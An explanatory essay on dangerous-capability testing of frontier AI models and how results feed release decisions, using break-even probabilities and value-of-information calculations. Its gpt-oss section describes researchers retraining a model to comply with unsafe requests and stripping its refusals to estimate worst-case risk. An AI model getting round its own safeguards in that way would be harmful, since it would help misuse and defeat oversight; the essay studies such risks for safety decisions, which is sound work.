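# When More Dangerous-Capability Testing Changes the Decision to Release an AI Model

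## What capability evaluations and release thresholds are

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. AI companies run these tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, both during training and before release. The tests mainly cover helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, and automating AI research. The results inform the release decision, which is the choice of what to do with the finished model. Several companies have written down in advance a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they will add safeguards or hold a model back.

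A developer can nearly always run one more test. Each test takes money and specialists' time and may cause a delay, so it matters whether the result could change what the developer does. That depends on what the test measures and which actions the developer is choosing between.

Dangerous-capability tests differ from alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Even a perfectly obedient model can be dangerous if it obeys the wrong person. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, emphasizes who is using the model and what they already have. A model that can explain uranium enrichment barely helps a lone amateur, who has no centrifuges, but it might help a state with a civilian nuclear industry. The relevant measure is therefore how much closer a particular kind of actor gets to a particular harm with the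 model than with search engines, textbooks and other resources they already had.

### Kinds of evaluation, from cheapest to dearest

Nobody can run the obvious experiment for measuring this difference. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes it roughly as follows. Researchers would recruit determined people with no relevant training, give them some money, basic equipment and the model, and tell them to make and release a weapon. They would then compare this group's success with that of a group that had everything except the model. Real evaluations substitute for this experiment, and the more expensive ones generally resemble it more closely.

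The cheapest substitutes are automated. In a question set, the model answers questions on a subject such as virology, and software marks the answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, classes this as a benchmark. A second model can mark open-ended answers. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, explains that the institute makes this marking reliable by having specialists write the rubric and calibrating the marks against human ones. In a task suite, the model gets tools, such as a command line, and works through a job of many steps on its own. Hacking tests are often capture-the-flag exercises, where the model must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. The institute expects a round of automated tests to take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.

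Such a test produces only an answer or a captured flag, and the evaluator has to infer whether anyone could turn that into harm. The inference is much safer when a model fails, because designers usually set tasks that are easier than real weapon-making. A model that fails them very probably cannot advise on the real thing, while a model that passes may or may not be able to. Developers could use failures to argue that the risk was low, but in biology models mostly no longer fail. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reported in February that its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly. The company can't use those passes to argue that the risk is low, and they are not strong evidence that it is high either. A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them.

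A model's failure on a dangerous-capability test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to make it succeed. This work, called elicitation, includes better prompts, extra tools, more computing time and further training. Phuong (2024), in *Dangerous Capability Evals*, reported that a few weeks of elicitation at Google DeepMind raised test scores by roughly another 30%.

Expert red-teaming costs more because it uses people. A virologist or a professional hacker spends hours or days with the model, following up on promising answers and changing approach when it refuses. Testers at the AI Security Institute either probe the steps of a planned scenario or start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets. Experts test in more depth but cover fewer topics, and they usually try each scenario only once. They may test the model without safeguards, to find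 out what information it can provide, or with safeguards, to find out what a user could extract. A good result with safeguards is little evidence of what a thief could do with a stolen copy. In both cases, the evaluator still has to guess how a less skilled person would do, because an expert knows what to ask and notices when the answer is wrong.

An uplift study replaces that guess with a comparison. Researchers give one group the model and another only the internet, set both the same task, and measure the gap. Many of these studies happen entirely at a computer. CSIS cites one in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. That is a large effect on writing protocols, but only a laboratory trial directly tests whether the same people could carry them out.

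Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only. Together, the tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Participants received only safety training and, before the random assignment, four hours of general practice with AI models.

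Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In cell culture, which means keeping a line of cells alive and growing, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

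This result is evidence against a very large effect for novices using mid-2025 models, but it doesn't prove that the models gave no help. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only around a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Even this trial leaves a good deal to inference, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, they did the steps as separate tasks, and the cloning task was simpler than it would be in practice.

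### The actions open to a developer

People often talk about release as a yes-or-no question. In practice a developer who has a worrying result in hand can choose among at least these:

- release the model as it is;
- release it with stronger safeguards, such as filters on requests, checks on users, or better protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy);
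- restrict who may use it, for instance to vetted researchers;
- delay release until safeguards are ready or more evidence comes in;
- withhold it altogether.

A developer can combine these options. Before release, it can also pause training or withhold the model from its own staff. After release, it can stop taking new customers or withdraw the model. In its first safety policy, Anthropic (2023) wrote that it might, for example, offer a model to a small group of vetted researchers if the model's biological knowledge was useful for cancer research but also dangerous.

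The same test result can also lead to different actions depending on the circumstances. Under that policy, if a test was triggered during training and the security measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would apply them and continue training. If they were not ready, it would pause. So even when no result on a test would lead a developer to shelve a model, the result may still determine whether the model is released with an extra filter, or who gets access to it.

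### If-then commitments

Most company policies grew out of a conditional promise called an if-then commitment. The company promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, it will delay release or development until certain safeguards are in place. Carnegie Endowment gives the example of a model that can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. A company with such a model must reliably prevent users from getting that guidance and make it highly unlikely that terrorists will obtain the model's weights.

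The idea was developed at ARC Evals, an evaluation group now called METR, which advised Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy of 19 September 2023. Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens in laboratories, with stricter security and misuse controls at each level. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general scheme for other developers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December and graded risk from low to critical in four areas. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing only those that scored high or below. On 17 May 2024, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's version, which had a set of "Critical Capability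 Levels" and early-warning tests meant to give notice before a model reached one. Unlike the other two companies, Google DeepMind did not at first tie particular safeguards to particular levels. The policies keep changing, and METR's *Published company policies* lists eight later versions of Anthropic's alone, up to 3.4.

Since tests are imperfect and models improve between them, a developer who waits for clear proof that a model has crossed the threshold will sometimes act too late. Developers usually address this by setting an alert threshold, a lower score that triggers closer study or early safeguards. The gap between the two thresholds is a safety margin. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the company would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without improvements in technique. It aimed to set its tests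 to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the level that worried it. A model just under the alert threshold at one check could then grow fourfold by the next and still be short of that level, provided the factor of six was about right.

METR argued that such commitments should appeal both to people who expect catastrophe soon and to people who think the worry is premature, since development stops only if dangerous capabilities appear. This argument assumes that the evaluations are accurate enough, and that condition has turned out to matter a lot. After two and a half years, Anthropic wrote that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models had clearly come near a threshold, but no one could tell whether they had passed it, and in those cases the company applied the safeguards anyway.

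### When a test can change the decision

That ambiguity is a reason to test more, but a further test can change a decision only if at least one possible result would lead the developer to act differently, has a real chance of occurring, and would arrive before the developer acts.

A doctor who will prescribe the same antibiotic whatever the throat swab shows has no use for the swab. An AI test can be useless for the same reason, either because even the worst result would be too weak to act on or because the developer has already taken the precaution. Phuong said in 2024 that Google DeepMind's tests were not yet "at threshold". The hacking tests used toy puzzles written mainly for entertainment and training, and a model's success on them would not have justified drastic measures. Once a company has decided to apply safeguards while in doubt, another alarming score matters only if it calls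 for stronger safeguards, and a reassuring score matters only if it is strong enough to justify removing them. How strong it must be depends on the break-even probability, which is the probability of danger at which two actions have equal expected cost.

The second part concerns results that would matter but almost certainly won't occur. A positive malaria test would change a feverish patient's treatment, but there is little point in testing someone who has never left Norway. Similarly, when a developer repeats a saturated biology quiz on a stronger model, a failing score might well change the release decision, but nobody expects one.

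The most informative tests tend to finish too late to affect the release decision. Hong and colleagues finished their sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and two newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out while participants were still doing the laboratory work. Anthropic complains that more powerful models are available by the time a laboratory study is complete. A developer can delay release to make room for a slow test, but the delay is then one of the actions being compared and has its own drawbacks. The AI Security Institute saves time by designing and reviewing its tests before it gets access to the model. A late result may also still be in time for some other action. For example, Anthropic's 2023 policy provided for halting sales to new customers if a released model turned out to be more capable than the tests had indicated.

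*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies do not currently serve a "go/no-go" choice, and that researchers should therefore describe how AI changes what people do rather than pursue statistical power. This is partly right, since some of the more useful findings in the trial by Hong and colleagues are descriptive, such as that models gave usable step-by-step help with cell culture but often produced wrong DNA sequences for cloning. But a release decision also involves choosing among filters, user checks and delay, and a finding about where novices get stuck could well bear on which requests a filter should block. A study that bears on none of these choices may still be good science, but there is little reason to prioritize it in the few weeks before a release.

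## Finding the probability of danger at which the decision changes

Doctors often have to start treatment before they know what a patient has, and how sure they need to be depends on the disease and the treatment. As *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* explains, a doctor may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill and there is no time to wait. The same doctor will want to be almost certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer turned this reasoning into a formula in 1975, and in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) they extended it to deciding whether to run a test first.

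Suppose treating a patient who has the disease brings a net benefit *B*, and treating one who doesn't does a net harm *H*. If the probability of disease is *p*, the expected benefit of treatment is *pB* and the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*H*. These are equal when *p* = *H*/(*B* + *H*), and the doctor should treat only above that probability. If the benefit is nineteen times the harm, the threshold is 5%.

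### The break-even probability for adding safeguards

A developer deciding whether to add strong safeguards to a model is in much the same position. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, meaning that its abilities are past the capability threshold. The safeguards cost *c* whether or not the model is dangerous, which covers the engineering, any delay, and the legitimate requests that filters wrongly block. If the model is dangerous, the safeguards avert an expected harm *L*. Leaving them out therefore costs *pL* on average and adding them costs *c*, so the developer should add them when

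*p* > *c*/*L*.

The break-even probability is *c*/*L*. This is Pauker and Kassirer's formula with different symbols, since safeguards cause a harm of *c* if the model is harmless and a net benefit of *L* − *c* if it is dangerous.

As an illustration, let *c* = 10 and *L* = 200, in millions of dollars. The break-even probability is 5%. At a 2% chance of danger, the safeguards avert an expected harm of 4, which is less than the 10 they cost. At 20% they avert 40, so they are worth using. A test result changes the choice between these two actions only if it moves the developer's probability of danger across 5%, so even an alarming result that raises it from 20% to 60% doesn't change the choice.

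*p* and *L* are easy to confuse. *L* is an expected harm, so it already allows for the chance that nobody misuses a dangerous model. For example, an *L* of 200 could represent a 1% chance of a catastrophe with a harm of 20,000. *p* is the probability that the model has the dangerous ability. If the developer instead used the probability of the catastrophe, it would count the 1% twice and make the expected harm a hundred times too small. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, warn about similar double counting when doctors define a disease by the event that the treatment is meant to prevent.

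The break-even probability also depends on whose losses *L* includes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies that gain from arriving earlier but bear only part of the hazard that their speed adds. In the running example, the figure of 200 is meant to include harm to everyone. If the developer counted only the tenth of that harm that fell on itself, *L* would be 20 and the break-even probability would be 50%. Two people who agree about what a test showed can therefore disagree about whether to add safeguards, because they count different losses.

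### Adding the option of withholding the model

Now suppose the developer can also withhold the model, at a cost of 60 in lost revenue and lost benefits to users. Suppose too that the safeguards are imperfect. A dangerous model released without them does an expected harm of 200, and with them it still does some smaller harm *R*. The three expected costs are:

- 200*p* for releasing the model as it is;
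- 10 + *Rp* for releasing it with safeguards;
- 60 for withholding it.

If a dangerous model would still cause a harm of 100 with safeguards, they become worth adding when the probability of danger, *p*, reaches 10%, where 200*p* equals 10 + 100*p*. Withholding the model becomes the better choice at 50%, where 10 + 100*p* reaches 60. If the safeguards reduce the harm to 20, they are worth adding from about 5.6%, and withholding is never best, because releasing even a certainly dangerous model with these safeguards results in a loss of 30, half the loss from withholding it.

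| Harm left by the safeguards | Release as is | Release with safeguards | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 5% | above 5% | never |
| 20 | below 5.6% | above 5.6% | never |
| 100 | below 10% | 10% to 50% | above 50% |
| 180 | below 30% | never | above 30% |

In the bottom row, the safeguards are so weak that their benefits never outweigh their drawbacks, so the developer should switch directly from ordinary release to withholding the model when the probability of danger reaches 30%.

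The strength of the safeguards therefore determines which capability results matter. Suppose a developer puts the probability of danger at 70%. With safeguards that leave a loss of 20, releasing with safeguards has an expected cost of 24, so the developer should release the model with them. With safeguards that leave a loss of 100, the expected cost is 80, so the developer should withhold the model. If nobody has tested the safeguards properly, the developer doesn't know which case applies, and finding out would settle the decision. Another capability test that raised the probability from 70% to 90% would not change the decision in either case. A test would change it only by lowering the probability below 50% with the weaker safeguards, or below 5.6% with the stronger ones.

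A developer who already thinks a model is probably dangerous may well get more useful information from attacking its own safeguards than from testing the model again. At a 3% chance of danger, testing the model again is more useful, because plain release is the best choice however good the safeguards are.

Measuring the harm that remains despite safeguards is itself a research problem. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes one method, in which a red team measures how much time users would have to spend looking for holes in the safeguards. The developer estimates how much time it would take to cause harm without safeguards and how many novices would be willing to spend it, then calculates how much the extra effort reduces the risk. The red team's result is a real measurement, but the estimate of would-be attackers' willingness to persevere is mostly guesswork.

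### Irreversible releases and rivals' models

The figure of 200 is for a model that the developer runs on its own servers. If the developer discovers misuse, it can tighten the filters, ban users or withdraw the model. None of this works for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out, there is no way to roll back all the existing copies.

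Suppose that for this reason the expected harm from a dangerous model rises to 400. Users can also remove its safeguards with further training. If the safeguards avert almost nothing, the middle option disappears, and the developer must choose between publishing the weights and withholding them. The break-even probability is then 60/400, or 15%. The same model on the developer's own servers, with safeguards that leave a harm of 20, would be worth releasing even if it were certainly dangerous. In practice the break-even probability for publishing would probably be lower than 15%, because a developer who keeps the weights can still sell access to the model, and so loses less than 60 by not publishing.

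Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. They argue that the test results that trigger action should be set more conservatively for open weights, because a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. They also give a reason not to exaggerate the difference. Running and retraining the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and skill, so the added danger comes mainly from well-resourced attackers.

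A rival's release can raise the break-even probability. If a similar model without safeguards is already available, some of the people stopped by a developer's safeguards will use that model instead. In the two-action example, if four in five would do so, the safeguards avert a harm of 40 rather than 200, and the break-even probability rises from 5% to 25%.

But it is hard to know how much the averted harm falls. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions for the total risk of misuse to stay the same when a developer relaxes its safeguards to a rival's level. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. Accidents are different. Harm from bad health advice, for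 example, grows with the number of people using unsafe models, and a rival's lax safeguards don't protect the developer's own users.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI faced both complications in the summer of 2025, as it prepared to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make the larger model. Developers of earlier open-weight models had typically reported how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are weak evidence about the danger from an attacker who can train the refusals away.

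Wallace and colleagues therefore retrained the model as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars, and could retrain an existing model but not build a similar one from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without damaging its general ability. For biology, they trained it to browse the web while answering, and gave it specialist material that included laboratory protocols with deliberately planted errors. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

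They compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability. In biology, High means being able to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. The comparison with o3 is evidence about *p*, the probability that the model is dangerous, and the comparison with the open-weight models is evidence about *L*, the harm that OpenAI could avert by withholding the weights.

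In biology, the retrained model scored one point above o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and below o3 on OpenAI's other internal tests. It fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing. In hacking, the extra training barely helped. The model stayed below o3 on professional-level challenges, and no model broke into any of the five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon, which a short period of hacking practice would not fix.

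The retrained model was generally the strongest of the open models in biology, but on most tests another one came close. This depended partly on timing. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the testing, and OpenAI concluded that they were capable enough that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that even the retrained model did not reach High in biology or hacking, and the company released the weights on 5 August 2025.

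In this case the study addressed the right question, because safeguards that an attacker can remove should carry little weight in a decision to release a model irreversibly. Even filtering the training data seems to have achieved little. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology material, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a comparable model trained without that reduction.

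The comparison with open models was also cautious in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models. They therefore probably underestimated what those models could do and overstated what gpt-oss added. But their training data was fairly small and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did.

Outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was. METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR noted that o3 had already beaten expert baselines on three of four biology tests, so much depended on the fourth, ProtocolQA, a test of protocol debugging. It asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them. Outsiders also did not repeat the retraining.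 OpenAI said this would have taken too many resources, and that it had asked them to review its methods and results instead.

Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying on the comparison with other open models indefinitely. A series of releases could bring open models to High even if each one added very little. Williams and colleagues compare the problem to a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. The *International AI Safety Report* recommends setting a tolerable level of total risk before measuring how much each release adds.

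### Losses that nobody can quantify

This calculation seems to require numbers for catastrophes that have never happened. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that such events are rare, depend heavily on circumstances and leave little evidence for estimating their risk. If nobody can say whether *L* is 200 or 20,000, the formula may look like a way of making guesses seem precise.

Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, argues that a government agency that can't quantify a regulation's benefits should ask how large they would have to be to justify its costs. A developer can do something similar by trying a range of ratios of *L* to *c*, since the break-even probability depends only on that ratio. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the break-even rule to AI releases. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary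 delay, the developer should release only when the odds of danger are at most 1 to 100, or about 1%.

Finding the break-even probability often makes the disagreement about losses irrelevant. Suppose people at a company can't agree whether the harm averted is 20 or 1,000 times the cost of the safeguards. The break-even probability is then between 5% and 0.1%. If they all put the chance of danger between 10% and 30%, they should add the safeguards, and they can do so without having to agree on *L*.

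The reply fails when the ranges overlap. If the same people put the chance of danger between 0.5% and 10%, the answer depends on the numbers they can't agree on. Sunstein (2013), in *Nonquantifiable*, says that breakeven analysis is most useful when an agency can identify lower or upper bounds. For a new kind of catastrophe, there may be no bound that everyone accepts. Doctors have far more data, yet *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on the best way to determine a treatment threshold, despite several attempts.

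Using a ratio also doesn't supply *p*. There is no standard way to convert a score on a virology test into the probability that a novice could make a weapon, so someone still has to judge that probability. If withholding the model is an option, the developer also needs to know how much would be lost by withholding it and how much harm would remain with safeguards, in addition to the original ratio. In the running example, raising the remaining harm from 20 to 100 was enough to make withholding the best choice when *p* is above 50%.

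If *L* is a million times *c*, the break-even probability is one in a million, and no realistic test could bring a developer's estimate below that. Kaur's figures suggest that even a ratio of 100 requires a lot of testing. Starting from even odds, a developer would need 9,204 test prompts without a single harmful answer to rule out a harmful-answer rate of one in 1,000 in favour of a rate half as high. For a rate of one in 10,000, it would need 92,097. Someone who thinks the losses are effectively unlimited should therefore add the safeguards whatever the test results, and withhold the model unless the safeguards leave almost no risk.

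## Calculating what another test is worth

For losses of a more ordinary size, a developer can estimate what a test is worth before running it. The method comes from business statistics. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied statistical decision theory* (1961) showed how to value a sample before collecting it, and Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) developed the idea further.

The value of information is the expected reduction in loss from learning something before acting. To calculate it, the developer first finds the expected loss of the best action it could take without the test. It then finds the expected loss if it sees the test result first and chooses the best action for that result. The difference is the most it should pay for the test.

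In the running example, safeguards cost 10 (in millions of dollars), they avert an expected harm of 200 if the model is dangerous, and the break-even probability is 5%. Suppose the developer's prior, its starting estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous, is 4%. Without more information, the developer should release the model without safeguards, at an expected loss of 8. If it could find out for certain whether the model was dangerous, it would pay for safeguards only in the 4% of cases where they were needed, at an expected cost of 0.4. Perfect information is therefore worth 7.6. Real tests are worth less, so the developer can turn down any test costing more than 7.6 without knowing how accurate it is.

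### A test that is sometimes wrong

A test with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 40 would be dangerous and 960 harmless. The test would flag 32 of the dangerous models and 96 of the harmless ones. A flagged model is therefore dangerous with probability 32/128, or 25%, and a cleared model with probability 8/872, or 0.9%. The first probability is above the 5% threshold and the second is below it, so the developer should add safeguards if the test flags the model and release it as it is if the test clears it.

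The developer then adds safeguards 12.8% of the time, for an average loss of 1.28, and releases a dangerous model without safeguards 0.8% of the time, for an average loss of 1.6. The test therefore reduces the expected loss from 8 to 2.88, which makes it worth 5.12, about two thirds as much as perfect information. Three out of four flags are false alarms, but each false alarm causes a loss of only 10.

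Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities with less counting if the developer works in odds, meaning the probability of danger divided by the probability of no danger:

odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a test result is the probability of getting that result from a dangerous model divided by the probability from a harmless one. For a flag it is 0.8/0.1 = 8, and for a clear result it is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. A prior of 4% is odds of 1 to 24. A flag multiplies these odds by 8, giving 8 to 24, which is 25% again.

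Kaur uses this rule to argue that a red team's success rate is the wrong measure of its work. A red team that gets harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones has a high success rate, but the result of one attempt is very weak evidence of whether the model is dangerous or acceptable.

Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999) point out in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* that the probabilities after a test, weighted by how likely each result is, always average to the prior. Here, a 12.8% chance of ending at 25% and an 87.2% chance of ending at 0.9% average to the prior of 4%. A developer who expects the next test to lower its estimate on average should already have lowered it.

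### The range of priors in which the test matters

Suppose instead that the prior is 30%. The developer should now add safeguards, at a cost of 10. A flag would raise the probability to 77%, and a clear result would lower it to only 8.7%, which is still above 5%. The developer should therefore add the safeguards whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. Perfect information would still be worth 7.

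The test is also worth nothing at a prior of 0.4%, where even a flag raises the probability only to 3.1%. Doctors face the same problem with tuberculosis. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* describes patients in Uganda who are so likely to have the disease that they would still be above the treatment threshold after a negative result on Xpert, a rapid genetic test.

The test can change the decision only if the prior is between 0.65% and 19.1%. At the lower limit, a flag multiplies the odds by 8 and just raises them to the break-even odds of 1 to 19, so the prior odds are 1 to 152, or 0.65%. At the upper limit, a clear result multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.9 and just lowers them to 1 to 19, so the prior odds are 4.5 to 19, or 19.1%.

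Within this range, the test's value varies a lot with the prior, *p*. Below 5%, the developer would otherwise have released the model without safeguards. The test averts 160*p* of expected harm by catching dangerous models, and the developer spends 10 × (0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)) on safeguards for flagged ones, so the net gain is 153*p* − 1. Above 5%, the developer would otherwise have paid for safeguards. The test saves that expense on cleared models but lets through the harm from dangerous models it misses, so the net gain is 9 − 47*p*. The value peaks at 6.65 when the prior is exactly 5%, because without the test the two actions would look equally good.

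If running the test costs 1, it is worthwhile only where these expressions exceed 1, which narrows the range to 1.3% to 17.0%. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, make the same allowance for medical tests that are expensive or harmful. They also report the range of tuberculosis probabilities in which the Xpert test could change the treatment decision for hospital patients with HIV. For an unstable patient, doctors' choices implied that they would treat above a 3.4% chance of tuberculosis, and the range was 0.08% to 23%. For a stable patient, the treatment threshold was about 80% and the range was 8.2% to 97%. So at a 50% chance of tuberculosis, the test is useful only for the stable patient.

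### Why the values of tests do not add up

At a prior of 30%, two tests can be worth running even though one was worth nothing. Suppose the developer runs two tests whose errors are independent. If both come back clear, the probability of danger falls to 2.1%, and the developer can do without the safeguards. This happens 57.9% of the time and saves 5.79 on average. In 1.2% of all cases the model is dangerous and both tests miss it, for an average loss of 2.4. Together the tests are worth 3.39.

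This depends heavily on the tests making different mistakes. If the second test always gives the same result as the first, a second clear result adds no evidence, and the pair remains worthless. If the second test copies the first one's result 20% of the time and is otherwise independent, the pair's value falls by half, to 1.69, and at 40% it falls to zero.

Real tests probably share many of their errors. If one team writes two virology question sets and uses the same prompts and tools for both, a failure to draw out the model's full ability will probably affect both scores. Kaur similarly argues that an expert red-teamer who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial requires a different person to start again without having seen the first one's work.

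At a prior of 4%, one test is worth 5.12 and two independent tests are together worth 5.47. The second test adds only 0.35 because the first usually settles the choice. If each test costs 1, the developer should buy only one.

*All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves a general result that covers both cases. If none of a test's results would change the decision by itself, that test never makes another test less valuable, and may make it more valuable. It can't make the other test less valuable because someone who has both results can always ignore the one that doesn't help.

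In one example from Shah and colleagues, with three possible states of the world, a source of information that is worthless alone raises the value of another source by a quarter. It makes one state less likely, which leaves mainly the two states that the other source is good at telling apart. They also found that two sources can raise each other's value when each bears on a different choice. This could apply when a capability test informs whether to add safeguards and an attack on those safeguards informs whether to withhold the model.

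*The value of information from multiple sources of uncertainty in decision analysis* (1989) observed that analysts normally value sources of information one at a time. A developer that did this at a prior of 30% would reject each test as irrelevant and miss that the two together are worth 3.39. It should ask whether any combination of results it could realistically get would change its decision. It may not need to run every test in the combination, since at 30% it would run the second only if the first came back clear.

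### Delay as part of the cost

The cost of a test includes the delay it causes. Suppose each week of delay costs 0.5, counting both the developer's lost revenue and what users lose by waiting. A one-week test that costs 0.5 to run then has a total cost of 1. A laboratory trial with eight weeks of sessions, like the one by Hong and colleagues, would cost 4 in delay alone. If its accuracy were the same as before, it would be worth waiting for only at priors between 3.3% and 10.6%. A delay of more than about 13 weeks would cost more than the test could be worth at any prior.

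Only delay that the test causes should count. If engineers need six more weeks to finish other work on the model, a six-week test adds no delay. Rushing a test can also lower its value. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluators often get little time and limited access, which can make their work less rigorous. If hurrying cut the test's sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.5, its value at a prior of 4% would fall from 5.12 to 2.84. The developer should be willing to wait another four weeks to avoid that loss.

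The developer can also release the model with safeguards straight away and remove them later if the test results are good. This avoids the delay but makes the results less useful. Suppose 7 of the 10 goes on building the safeguards and 3 on running them. Removing them once they are built saves only 3, so the developer should remove them only if the chance of danger is below 1.5%. At a prior of 30%, two clear results lower that chance to 2.1%, which would have justified leaving the safeguards out but doesn't justify removing them.

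### Checking whether the answer holds

Since every number in the example is a guess, the developer should change them one at a time and see whether the conclusion survives.

| Change to the example | Priors at which the test matters | Value at 4% | Value at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65% to 19.1% | 5.12 | 0 |
| Sensitivity 0.5 | 1.0% to 8.7% | 2.84 | 0 |
| Sensitivity 0.95 | 0.55% to 48.6% | 6.26 | 3.45 |
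| Specificity 0.7 | 1.9% to 15.6% | 3.20 | 0 |
| Averted harm 50 | 3.0% to 52.9% | 0.32 | 3.90 |
| Averted harm 1,000 | 0.13% to 4.3% | 0.72 | 0 |

At a prior of 4%, a test costing 1 remains worth running under every change in accuracy. It stops being worth running if the averted harm is 50, because plain release is then nearly always right, or if the averted harm is 1,000, because using the safeguards is then nearly always right. At a prior of 30%, lowering the averted harm to 50 makes the test more useful, because the break-even probability rises to 20% and a clear result can then bring the probability of danger below it.

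So the estimate of harm matters at least as much as the test's accuracy. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, recommend the value of information for comparisons like this because it gives a monetary value for removing the uncertainty in each input. Suppose the developer thinks harms of 50 and 1,000 are equally likely. At a prior of 4%, finding out which is right would be worth 4, and the capability test would be worth 4.52. These values can't be added together either. Once the developer had run the test, learning the harm as well would be worth nothing more, because the developer would add safeguards after a flag and leave them out otherwise, whichever harm was right.

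### Error rates without confirmed cases

The calculation requires knowing the 0.8 and the 0.9. Medical researchers estimate such figures by trying a test on patients whose condition they already know from another method. Nobody has a set of AI models known to have enabled a biological attack, so nobody can count how many of them a test would have flagged.

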